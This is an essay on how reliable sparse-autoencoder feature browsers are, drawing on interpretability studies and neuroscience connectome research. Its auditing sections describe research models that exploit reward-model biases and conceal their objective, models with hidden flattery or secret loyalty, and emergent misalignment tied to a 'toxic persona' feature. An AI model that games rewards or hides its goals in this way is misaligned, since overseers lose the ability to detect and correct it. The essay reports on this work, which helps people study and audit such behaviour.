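A label at the top of the page gives readers a theory before they see any evidence, and they may then look only for examples that fit it. Someone who first read GPT-5's label for the "Hates" feature, for instance, would have found a third-person verb in every film title and might not have noticed that the verb was always the same.

Nobody appears to have measured this by showing people the same page with and without its label. The closest evidence from people is the anchoring in Xuan and colleagues' interviews, which were about charts. Tian and colleagues' experiment with a language model offers another hint. When they asked the model to write new texts similar to a feature's examples, adding an automatic label made the texts less likely to activate the feature than when the model saw the examples alone. They suspected that the labels were too general.

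People who begin with hand-picked features, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, may expect every feature to be that clear. In Paulo and Belrose's test, a third of the features scored above 80%, but one in seven scored below 30%, not far above chance.

Borowski and colleagues found that people did slightly better on hand-picked units than on random ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. That is mildly reassuring, but the experiment used the easiest version of the task and had only ten participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Zimmermann and colleagues later found that units that were easy to understand from extreme images weren't necessarily easy to understand from less extreme ones. A curator who chooses features by their top examples could therefore pick some whose lower-ranked examples make little sense.

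### What designers could change

Researchers have tested some possible remedies, but not on feature pages:

| Change | Cost to the user | Tested with people? |
|---|---|---|
| Show inactive or very weak examples beside the strongest | More examples to compare | Yes, with images: accuracy rose (Borowski and colleagues) |
| Use bars instead of shading | More space on the screen | Yes, with coloured text: the word-length effect disappeared (Schuff and colleagues) |
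| Explain what each panel can't show and point to one that can | About six minutes of practice | Yes, with charts of a credit model (Xuan and colleagues) |
| Take examples from several kinds of text | Several lists to read | Apparently not, though Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend it to researchers |
| Let users expand each snippet | More reading | Apparently not |
| Hide the label until the user has made a guess | An extra step for each feature | Apparently not |
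| Start visitors on random features | More dull or confusing pages | Apparently not |

Adding inactive examples looks like the best place to start, because it is easy and there is some evidence that it works. For text, the most useful ones would probably be near misses, such as a sentence about a bridge that doesn't activate the bridge feature. That would show a visitor the limits of what the feature responds to, which a random sentence about cooking would not.

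At a normal reading speed, 20 snippets of 32 tokens take about two minutes to read, and 20 passages of 128 tokens take about eight. It makes sense to show the short version by default and let readers expand the ones that puzzle them.

Hiding labels everywhere would make searching very slow. A browser could keep them in the search results and hide them only on feature pages. Visitors who search would still have seen the label, so this would work best for people who arrive by a direct link or by running their own text. Neuronpedia's old labelling game also showed players the examples first.

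A browser could also turn the intruder test into a short quiz. Before accepting a label, the visitor would try to find the inactive snippet in each of three sets of five, which would take a minute or two. Someone guessing at random would get all three right less than 1% of the time ($0.2^3 = 0.008$). At least one set should come from the feature's weaker activations, because otherwise a visitor who understood only the strongest examples could pass.

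## Does open-ended browsing lead researchers to real findings?

A visitor can read a feature page correctly and still learn nothing important about the model. Browsing is useful when it suggests an idea that someone later confirms by changing the model's activations or by checking against an answer known in advance. Such cases are rare, and in two prominent ones browsing contributed less than its supporters might hope.

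### The case for looking first

Lindsey and colleagues argue that the mechanisms inside AI models are often too surprising to guess, so researchers need to start by "just looking at the data" before they have anything to test. They compare this to biology, where careful records of finches' beaks inspired the theory of evolution. A probe, a small classifier trained to detect one chosen concept in a model's activations, can find only what the researcher thought of. An SAE produces its own list of candidates, such as the base64 feature that nobody understood until researchers decoded its examples. Lindsey and colleagues recommend that researchers then run targeted experiments once they have a hypothesis.

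The comparison with finches is a little too generous to feature browsers. A finch's beak is the same no matter who measures it, but a feature exists only because someone trained an SAE, and another training run might not produce it. The essay also uses the history of biology to recommend observing models' behavior from the outside, and it credits that approach with many discoveries. Someone who reads thousands of a model's answers is arguably more like a naturalist than someone who reads feature pages.

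### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model with a secret objective. The model had learned of about 50 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. It exploited these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, and hid that it was doing so.

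SAEs at first looked like the best tool for this kind of audit. Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind the game, later wrote that semantic search, which here meant searching the model's training data by meaning without looking inside the model, had turned out to be a good baseline. Marks concluded that tasks on which interpretability beats simpler methods are rarer than people had thought. The comparison matters less to an outside auditor, who usually can't see the training data.

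In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B so that others could practise on it. Their version almost never revealed its objective, even when questioned by an automated system that already had that information. They then ranked SAE features by total activation on the token that introduces the assistant's reply, and examined the top 20. One of these fired where the model added needless decimal places, recommended a film or told the user to vote. It also fired on the training documents that described these biases, so it linked behaviours that look unrelated.

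However, the researchers knew which habits to look for. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical writing, and sometimes to text about machine learning. An auditor who opened its ordinary page would have seen a vague science feature and probably moved on. The researchers aren't sure that finding the feature would have helped a team.

A follow-up, *43 sae features differentiate concealment from confession*, replaced browsing with statistics. It compared replies in which the model hid its objective with replies in which it confessed, and corrected for the number of features tested. Without this correction, a standard 5% significance test would flag about 2,500 of 50,000 meaningless features. Forty-three features passed, but some reflected ways of writing the model had before it learned to deceive.

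The broadest test used AI agents instead of people. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Access to SAE features helped little on any type of model, while a tool that had the model complete many varied pieces of text raised the rate to 58.0%.

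This result is discouraging for SAEs, though the agent saw only lists of features from 50 generic prompts and couldn't open pages or follow up a hunch. It also tended to waste good evidence because it underused some tools and had trouble telling signal from noise. A patient person might do better with the same features, but the experiment didn't include any people.

### What browsing added to the persona result

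OpenAI's study of misaligned models is a better advertisement for SAEs. Earlier researchers had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. They discovered this by watching the model's behaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE with 2.1 million features to look for the cause:

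1. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after various kinds of harmful training, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They kept the top 1,000.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features and kept the ten that produced the most malicious answers without making the model incoherent. Turning the same features down made the misaligned models less malicious.
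3. They then read the ten features' top-activating examples, with help from automatic labels.

The researchers therefore needed to interpret only the ten features they had already selected by ranking and steering. The most powerful was number 10 in the original ranking, so someone reading down the list would have reached it quickly, but without steering they could not have known that it mattered more than the other nine.

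Reading the examples did suggest an explanation. Feature 10 fired on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chat data it fired on prompts that tried to get around the model's safeguards by asking it to play a role. The researchers named it "toxic persona". They suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters from ordinary text, and that training on bad advice strengthened the whole character as well as the habit of giving bad advice. The feature's promoted tokens would have been much less helpful. For another of the ten features, which fires on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, its list of promoted tokens starts with "align", "Spe" and "preferably".

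The name of one feature, "sarcasm in fiction", also matched how the models behaved. The feature was more active in models trained on cartoonishly bad advice than in models trained on subtly bad advice, and the models trained on cartoonish advice gave more absurd answers. This is only suggestive, because Wang and colleagues trained only one model on each dataset for the comparison. In a stronger result, the toxic persona feature became more active when just 5% of the training examples were bad, while the test of the model's answers still showed no misalignment.

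Undirected browsing might have found the same features. When the researchers repeated the ranking using only the harmful training data, without the prompts that reveal the misbehaviour, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100. A person could read 100 pages in an afternoon and might well have noticed a cluster of villains and sarcasm. But the researchers acknowledge that this was an easy audit. They already knew what the misbehaviour was and could reproduce it at will, and the harmful training was so brief and narrow that its effects were likely to stand out.

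### Guesses that can't be wrong

Before SAEs became popular, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that looking at examples encourages researchers to pick the ones that fit, sometimes without realising it. People can see what they expect in an ambiguous display, as they might in a Rorschach inkblot. An attractive display can give them a strong feeling of understanding, whether or not that understanding is accurate. Leavitt and Morcos advised anyone impressed by a picture to "question their 'wow'".

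They also criticise the guesses themselves. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how a network works can't be falsified, because nobody has said what would count as evidence against it. The prediction that such neurons exist can be falsified, but confirming it provides little evidence about what they do. Many reports from feature browsers only confirm that a model has a particular feature, such as one for sarcasm or the Golden Gate Bridge. These findings aren't surprising, since a model with millions of features probably has one that fits most common ideas.

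People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people were confident they knew how everyday devices such as zips worked until they had to explain them. Leavitt and Morcos cite two experiments with heatmaps meant to show which parts of an input a model relied on. The heatmaps didn't help people predict the model's answers in one experiment and helped only slightly in the other.

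Researchers have the same trouble with SAEs. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, researchers describe being "initially tricked by promising results", but the SAEs' advantage disappeared each time they found a strong simpler method to compare against. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs seemed good at revealing misleading patterns and poor-quality data, both tasks well suited to browsing, but that simple methods achieved similar results.

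### Readable features in untrained models

If a readable page shows that a model has learned something, an untrained model shouldn't produce readable pages. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on language models with random weights. They had a language model label the features, then scored the labels by fuzzing. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but differed more for small models.

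Even with random weights, a model starts from similar numbers each time the word "coffee" appears, so an SAE can learn a "coffee" feature from a model that has learned nothing about coffee. When the researchers instead gave every occurrence of a word new random numbers, the scores fell almost to chance. The readable features in the random models seem to come from patterns in the text that random weights preserve and perhaps strengthen.

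Earlier experiments gave different results. Bricken and colleagues found that such scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and another group found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that the one-layer result fits their own finding about small models, and that chess is too different from language to settle the question. They have also narrowed their claim. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, while the current title is only about the scores, and they say explicitly that SAEs may still capture more from trained models.

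The same researchers found one difference by measuring how many distinct tokens each feature responds to. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. As a rule of thumb, a browser page on which every example highlights the same word could have come from an untrained model. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, which also responds to mentions of the bridge in other languages and to photographs of it, is much harder to explain that way.

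In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. They measured interpretability and also tested whether features could be used to change one fact without changing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan but still say its people speak French. On this test, SAEs with partly random directions scored 0.73 and normal ones scored 0.72.

The directions in these SAEs were only partly random, because training could rotate each one by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, where random directions are almost at right angles to one another, that leaves a lot of room for learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, one type of SAE scored only 0.57–0.62 on the same test, compared with 0.72–0.74 for its normal version. When they fixed the encoder, so that each feature responded to a random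 pattern, only about 30% of the features had interpretability scores above 0.7. So training an SAE properly does help, and the near-ties are evidence against the tests more than against SAEs. The researchers also interpret the near-ties this way.

Browsers could make it routine to compare features with random directions. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), an atlas of features from a model of patients' disease histories, produces the same kind of feature card for random directions as for SAE features. If readers can't tell the two sets of cards apart, they shouldn't draw conclusions from the readable ones.

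### When a coffee feature fires on coffins

Earlier demonstrations mostly used features someone had picked because they worked. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with Neuronpedia's tools, using Llama 3.1 8B and SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer.

The work went well at first. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, though it missed specialist terms such as "portafilter". It fired more strongly on sentences more closely related to coffee. When the researchers turned the feature up, Llama's answer about its favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee.

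Other features didn't match their labels. One labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also fired on the exposure setting of a camera. One for Morocco fired on other words containing "mor". A second coffee feature, in layer 29, fired on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, Llama wrote "casket" instead of "coffin", which confirmed that the label was wrong.

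The study can't show how common such failures are, because the researchers chose their examples instead of sampling at random. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to rely on features for safety. That argument is fair for safety checks but weaker for exploration, where a bad label does little harm as long as somebody tests it before believing it.

### Why DeepMind cut back

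In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of basic SAE research. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would eventually be important, they should already be better than simpler methods at something useful. They chose to test detection of prompts with harmful intent, including prompts disguised by tricks the detector hadn't seen in training.

An ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on prompts that used new tricks. No single SAE feature was adequate even on the training data. A combination of about 20 features was, but it did noticeably worse on the new prompts. A probe trained only on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than the ordinary probe, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

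This result was only one part of the team's reasoning. Other groups had reported disappointing results for steering and for making models forget information, and most of the successes involved rather contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues also mention that many of the features that activate on an arbitrary sentence have no clear explanation, which any visitor to Neuronpedia can see by typing one in.

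Marks objected that the probing task was a poor test, since even a perfect SAE might not beat a probe at sorting prompts. That seems right, so we can learn little about browsing from the experiment. The team's main success with SAEs came from something close to browsing. The features helped them notice that harmful and harmless prompts in their data were formatted differently, for example in whether they ended in brackets, a difference a probe could have used as a shortcut. They think they could probably have found this without SAEs, given more time.

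The team still sees a role for SAEs in investigating mysterious failures. But another participant in the discussion with Marks pointed out that it is still unclear whether SAEs lead to better hypotheses than methods that need only a model's outputs. This is probably the most important gap in the case for browsing. The persona study shows that features can lead researchers to a good hypothesis, but no second team tried the same problem with only the model's answers.

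### From a browsed guess to a test

Suppose someone comes across the layer 29 feature from Ronge and colleagues, sees the label "references to coffee" and a few examples about coffee shops, and wants to know whether the label is right.

It helps to write down a guess about a feature along with rival explanations. "This feature is how Llama thinks about coffee" is too vague to be proven wrong. A better version is that the feature fires on text about coffee, whatever the wording, and makes Llama more likely to mention coffee. One rival explanation is that it responds to the letters "coff", and another is that it does both.

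**2. Find cases where the guesses disagree.** More sentences about coffee shops would fit all three, so they are useless here. These tests are better:

| Test | Coffee | The letters "coff" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences about coffins | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Sentences about espresso that never use the word "coffee" | Active | Inactive | Active |
| A funeral sentence that would normally end in "coffin", with the feature suppressed | Llama still writes "coffin" | Llama avoids "coffin" | Llama avoids "coffin" |

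The third step is to set the pass mark before running the test. Someone who hasn't seen the page writes 20 sentences about espresso and 20 about coffins. The guess that the feature responds to coffee passes if the feature fires on at least 16 of the first set and at most 4 of the second. A feature that fired at random on half of all sentences would have about a 0.6% chance of meeting each condition and almost no chance of meeting both.

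**4.** The tester repeats step 3 with 100 random features from the same layer. If several of them also pass, the sentences probably differ in some way unrelated to coffee, such as their length.

**5. Researchers can change the feature and measure the output.** Someone testing the coffee guess might predict that suppressing the feature will at least halve the probability of "coffee" where Llama would normally write it, but lower the probability of "coffin" by less than a tenth. Suppressing random features by the same amount shows how much of any drop comes simply from disturbing the model. A stricter version of the test, in the spirit of Leavitt and Morcos, includes the prediction that the effect will be larger where the feature is more active.

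Ronge and colleagues have already tried small versions of two of these tests. The feature fired on "coffin", and suppressing it made Llama write "casket", so the coffee guess failed both times. The espresso sentences would distinguish between the other two guesses. The researchers say the feature also fires on terms related to coffee, but their example is "coffee shop", which contains the letters "coff". If espresso activates it, a more accurate label would be "coffee, and words beginning with 'coff'". The tester would then need new sentences to check that label, because the old ones helped produce it.

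## Does a catalogue of units amount to understanding? What brain atlases show

If someone tested every feature in a dictionary as carefully as the coffee feature, they would know what millions of features respond to, but they might still be unable to explain how the model gets from a question to an answer. Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem since 1986, when they finished cataloguing the neurons of a small worm.

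### What the worm's wiring diagram predicted

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and its hermaphrodites always have 302 neurons. White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) published the first map of an animal's whole nervous system in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. They photographed thousands of very thin slices of the worm under an electron microscope and traced each neuron from slice to slice by hand, which took 15 years (Emmons, 2015, *The beginning of connectomics*). The map has about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a signalling chemical onto another, 2,000 connections to muscles, and 600 electrical connections.

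Most of the paper was a catalogue. Each type of neuron had an entry with a map, sample images and a list of the neurons it connects to. The journal's editor didn't concern himself with these entries because "few will read the detail".

Some of the neurons' jobs were easy to guess from the map. One set of motor neurons seemed to drive forward crawling and another backward crawling, and researchers confirmed this by killing the cells with a laser. Some cells just under the skin looked like touch sensors, and worms without them did not react to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair. In both cases the behaviour was simple and only a few steps separated the neurons from the muscles.

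Other behaviours were much harder to explain. Emmons (2024) reports in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the functions of 26 of the worm's 46 classes of interneuron, the neurons between sensors and motor neurons, are still largely unknown. Emmons used an algorithm to sort the neurons and muscles into ten communities, but warned that the exact boundaries may be arbitrary. The algorithm separated some closely related neurons that probably do the same thing. People who sort features into supernodes have the same difficulty.

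The map has also led to predictions that nobody would have made by looking at it. *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* (Yan, Vértes and colleagues, 2017) uses a rule from control theory that the worm needs at least $k$ independent signals to control $k$ muscles independently. In one part of the network, five motor neurons carry independent signals to seven muscles, so the worm can control five of the seven independently. Without a neuron called PDB, it could control only four, even though signals could still reach all seven.

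Nobody had previously linked PDB to movement. When the researchers killed it in 43 worms, 63.8% of their deep turns were towards the belly, compared with 81.9% in untreated worms. The researchers also predicted which individual neurons in another class would affect movement, and were right about all four they tested. These are impressive results, but the theory predicted only that the worms would move abnormally, and the researchers had to watch them to find out how.

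A broader test was less encouraging. Randi, Sharma and colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the worm's head, and compared the results with a simulation based on the wiring diagram. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. But across all pairs the simulation's $R^2$ was below zero, so it predicted the size of the responses worse than guessing the average each time.

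Part of the reason is that neurons can release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation had predicted would stay quiet. The responses were weak or absent in mutant worms that can't release chemicals in this way. The worms were immobilised and genetically altered, so their nervous systems may not have behaved quite normally, but the map still clearly left out a kind of connection that affects how neurons respond.

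### Neuroscience on a computer chip

Methods for studying brains are hard to judge because nobody knows the right answer. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. Engineers understand the chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next.

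The researchers used a simulation that recorded the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up three games: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The table compares some of their results with the facts:

| Method | Result | What the chip really does |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each transistor in turn | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped every game, and the other 385 stopped one or two | Transistors perform basic operations, such as parts of an addition, and none is specific to a game |
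| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel | A few transistors seemed to track brightness closely | The five that the researchers show have no direct role in setting it |
| Use past activity in one region to predict activity in another | The registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results | True, but the accumulator also affects the registers, and the method missed this |
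| Break all the activity down into six patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they say little about how the chip computes |

The brightness result should worry anyone who uses feature pages. A page for one of those transistors would show a clear theme, and a user could reasonably label it "bright pixels", but the apparent link probably arose because brightness and activity both vary between stages of a game.

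The six patterns are the study's closest equivalent to a dictionary, because the method describes the whole chip's activity as a sum of a few parts. It found a clock signal, and "clock" would have been an accurate label. But even with accurate labels for all six patterns, nobody could have worked out the chip's cycle of reading and carrying out instructions.

Neuroscientists disagreed about what the experiment meant. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas recalls that some people at a workshop loved the idea while others accused the researchers of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, they rewire themselves as they learn, and they have no software separate from their hardware.

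AI models fall somewhere between a brain and the simulated chip. Like a brain, a model learns, and it stores what it has learned in the same connections that do the computing. But as with the chip, researchers can record every number inside a model and rerun it exactly. The chip experiment is therefore a fair warning about AI models in at least one respect, because it shows that people can have complete data on a system and still not know what it is doing.

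Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) argued instead, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, that an engineer would have first studied the game, including how the characters move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and then looked for the parts responsible. The recordings covered about ten seconds of each game with nobody playing, and the analysis began without any idea of what the chip had to do. Jonas and Kording partly agree, suggesting that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation.

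Jonas and Kording may also judge the methods slightly too harshly. *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014) had already applied an algorithm to the wiring in one region of the same chip. The algorithm picked out several groups of transistors that chip designers would recognise, including one that controls how three registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. Jonas and Kording call this result "superficially impressive". The grouping doesn't explain the chip, but an engineer with no other information would probably be glad to have it.

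### Selective units and important units

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by what it is selective for, meaning what it responds to more than to other things. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues (2018) tested whether the selective units in image-recognition networks are also the important ones. They measured how strongly each unit favoured one category of image, then switched units off and measured the effect on the network's performance.

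Units with a clear preference were no more important than units without one. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, more selective units tended to be less important, with a rank correlation of −0.43. This correlation came mostly from the early layers, and there was none in later layers.

Another group soon got the same result when it removed units one at a time, but when it removed several together, selectivity seemed mildly useful. This can happen when units duplicate each other. If two units both detect cats and the network needs only one of them, removing either one has no effect, but removing both would show that the network depended on them. A separate study found that units selective for the orientation of edges were more important than less selective ones.

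Leavitt and Morcos pointed out that removing a unit from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. For *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), they instead trained networks with a reward or penalty for selectivity, and found that more selectivity wasn't generally better. In follow-up work, less selective networks performed better on images with natural kinds of damage, while more selective ones performed better on images designed to fool them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) then found that selectivity is important for learning early in training.

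So selectivity matters at some times and for some purposes, but it's a poor guide to which units a trained network depends on. These experiments used neurons in vision models, and SAE features may behave differently, but a clear theme on a feature's page is still evidence only of selectivity.

### A broken radio and a barn owl

Lazebnik's (2002) humorous but serious paper *Can a biologist fix a radio?* inspired the chip experiment. Lazebnik imagines biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with the methods they use on cells. They buy many identical radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and then remove parts one at a time. One researcher finds that the music stops without a long metal object and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds that some radios don't need it but do need a graphite object, the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until somebody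 discovers a switch that determines which of the two the radio uses.

The biologists end up with a full list of parts and connections and a record of what happens when they remove each part. This is enough to fix a radio in which one part has visibly burnt out, but not one in which several adjustable parts are slightly out of tune, because those parts look normal and have the usual connections. An engineer could fix either fault, and Lazebnik attributes this to the circuit diagram, which uses standard symbols and gives a value for each part.

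By this standard, a label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" is the same kind of description as the biologists'. An attribution graph is closer to a circuit diagram because its arrows have numerical strengths, but it covers only one prompt, whereas a radio's circuit diagram is correct for every station.

A circuit diagram is also short. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) defines reverse engineering as a summary that is both faithful and economical. A catalogue of 34 million features could be faithful if all its labels were right, but it would be too long to be economical.

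Krakauer and colleagues think that a good explanation usually has to start from behaviour. They quote the neuroscientist David Marr, who compared studying perception through neurons to studying a bird's flight through its feathers. Knowing that birds fly by flapping their wings helps us ask useful questions about feathers, but an ostrich feather alone is unlikely to lead anyone to discover flight.

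Their best example is the barn owl, which can locate a sound in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress suggested how a brain could use this difference. Signals from the two ears travel along paths with different delays to a row of detector neurons, each of which fires only when both signals arrive together. A sound that reaches the left ear 100 microseconds early triggers the detector whose left-hand path is 100 microseconds slower. The position of the active detector therefore shows where the sound came from. Physiologists later found much of this arrangement in owls. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have recognised it from recordings without the theory.

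Gerbils solve the same problem with a different circuit, so knowing the task isn't enough to identify the mechanism. Research can also start with a unit instead of a task. Researchers noticed the worm's touch sensors because of how they looked under a microscope, and browsing a model's features can similarly suggest hypotheses. In both cases, somebody still has to connect the unit to something the animal or model does.

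What researchers find also depends on the inputs they test. Electric fish find prey by sensing small distortions in an electric field that they generate. For years, researchers distorted the field around the whole fish, which the fish treated as a signal from another fish. When researchers switched to small, local distortions like those that prey cause, they found a filtering system in the brain that the earlier experiments had missed. Feature pages built only from web text could similarly miss behavior that appears only on other kinds of input.

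### Better maps of a fly and a mouse

The strongest evidence for atlases comes from the fruit fly. In 2024, researchers completed a wiring diagram of the adult fly's brain. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* describes a simulation of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses built from that diagram.

The simulation is simple. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the strength of the connection. The voltage leaks away over time, but if it reaches a threshold first, the receiving neuron fires too. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 10 and gets 6 from one neighbour and 5 from another. Neither is enough alone, but if both fire at nearly the same moment, the total is about 11 and the neuron fires. The signalling chemical each neuron is predicted to release determines whether its connections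 raise or lower the voltage.

With its simulated sugar-tasting neurons activated, the model accurately predicted which other neurons respond to sugar in real flies. It also predicted which neurons a fly needs to extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. So a model built from a wiring diagram and almost no other biology can make correct predictions about particular neurons.

This may not conflict with the poor results from the worm, because the tests were very different. The fly test measured whether a model could identify the neurons involved in one well-studied behaviour, while Randi and colleagues tested predictions of the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons, most of which had no known function in common. A fly simulation might also do badly on the second kind of test.

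*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, published in 2025, describes how the MICrONS project recorded about 75,000 neurons in one mouse while it watched videos, then mapped the same piece of brain. The map contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses, but researchers have checked and corrected only some of the neurons. For *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, they trained an artificial neural network to predict each neuron's responses and compared these with the wiring. Neurons that respond to similar things were more likely to connect to each other.

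A rule like this is much shorter than a list of half a billion synapses, and researchers needed the catalogue to find it. However, the project's ability to predict responses comes mostly from the recordings. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a network that learned from neurons' responses to natural videos and could then predict responses to other kinds of images. The network is useful for experiments, but it is another large neural network that somebody would have to explain.

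### How feature catalogues compare

These atlases were most useful when researchers had a nearly complete map of the connections, units they could reliably identify, a particular behaviour to explain and a way to intervene.

An AI model does better than any animal on the first of these. Its developers know the exact size and sign of every connection between its neurons, and no signals travel outside the network. But researchers have to estimate the connections between features, using a dictionary that captures only part of the model's activity. Anthropic's tests of its attribution graphs suggest that these estimates are still fairly good, and perhaps a better guide to influence than the worm's wiring diagram, although the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

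Feature catalogues are weakest at identifying their units. Every worm has a PDB neuron, so one laboratory can check another's results, and the 1986 map is still useful. A feature has a reliable identity only within its own dictionary. Two people who use the same Gemma Scope dictionary can discuss the same numbered feature. But Gemma 3 needed new dictionaries, and researchers cannot assume that findings about a Gemma 2 feature apply to any feature in the new dictionaries.

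Brain atlases also benefit from knowledge about types of neuron. Once researchers know which chemical a type releases, they can usually guess whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. The fly model's connections were labelled excitatory or inhibitory in this way. Researchers have begun to sort features into types, such as those that detect a word and those that make the model output it, but these types are much cruder than neuron types, and a feature can belong to more than one.

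An AI model's behaviour is easy to observe, since anyone can give it thousands of prompts. But browsers usually start from a feature rather than from behaviour. OpenAI's persona study started from malicious answers and looked for the features behind them, which is closer to what Krakauer and colleagues recommend.

The greatest advantage of feature catalogues is that users can intervene quickly and easily. Testing the neuron PDB took 43 worms with it destroyed and 35 for comparison, whereas a visitor to Neuronpedia can suppress a feature and see the result within seconds. But Jonas and Kording could also easily remove any transistor, and they got a list of transistors that seemed to belong to particular games. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* points out that damage to one part of a network can affect distant parts not directly connected to it, so even removing every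 unit in turn may not show what each one contributes. Quick interventions are most valuable when users have a specific prediction to test, and when they can change several units together in case some duplicate each other.

Jonas and Kording suggest that neuroscientists try their methods on systems with known answers before trusting them on brains. Researchers could test feature browsers this way by building a small language model that follows an algorithm they wrote, then training an SAE on it. People would browse the features, change any they liked and try to write down the algorithm. If they produced accurate labels but no algorithm, they would have identified parts of the model without understanding how it works, much as someone could find a chip's clock without learning how the chip computes.
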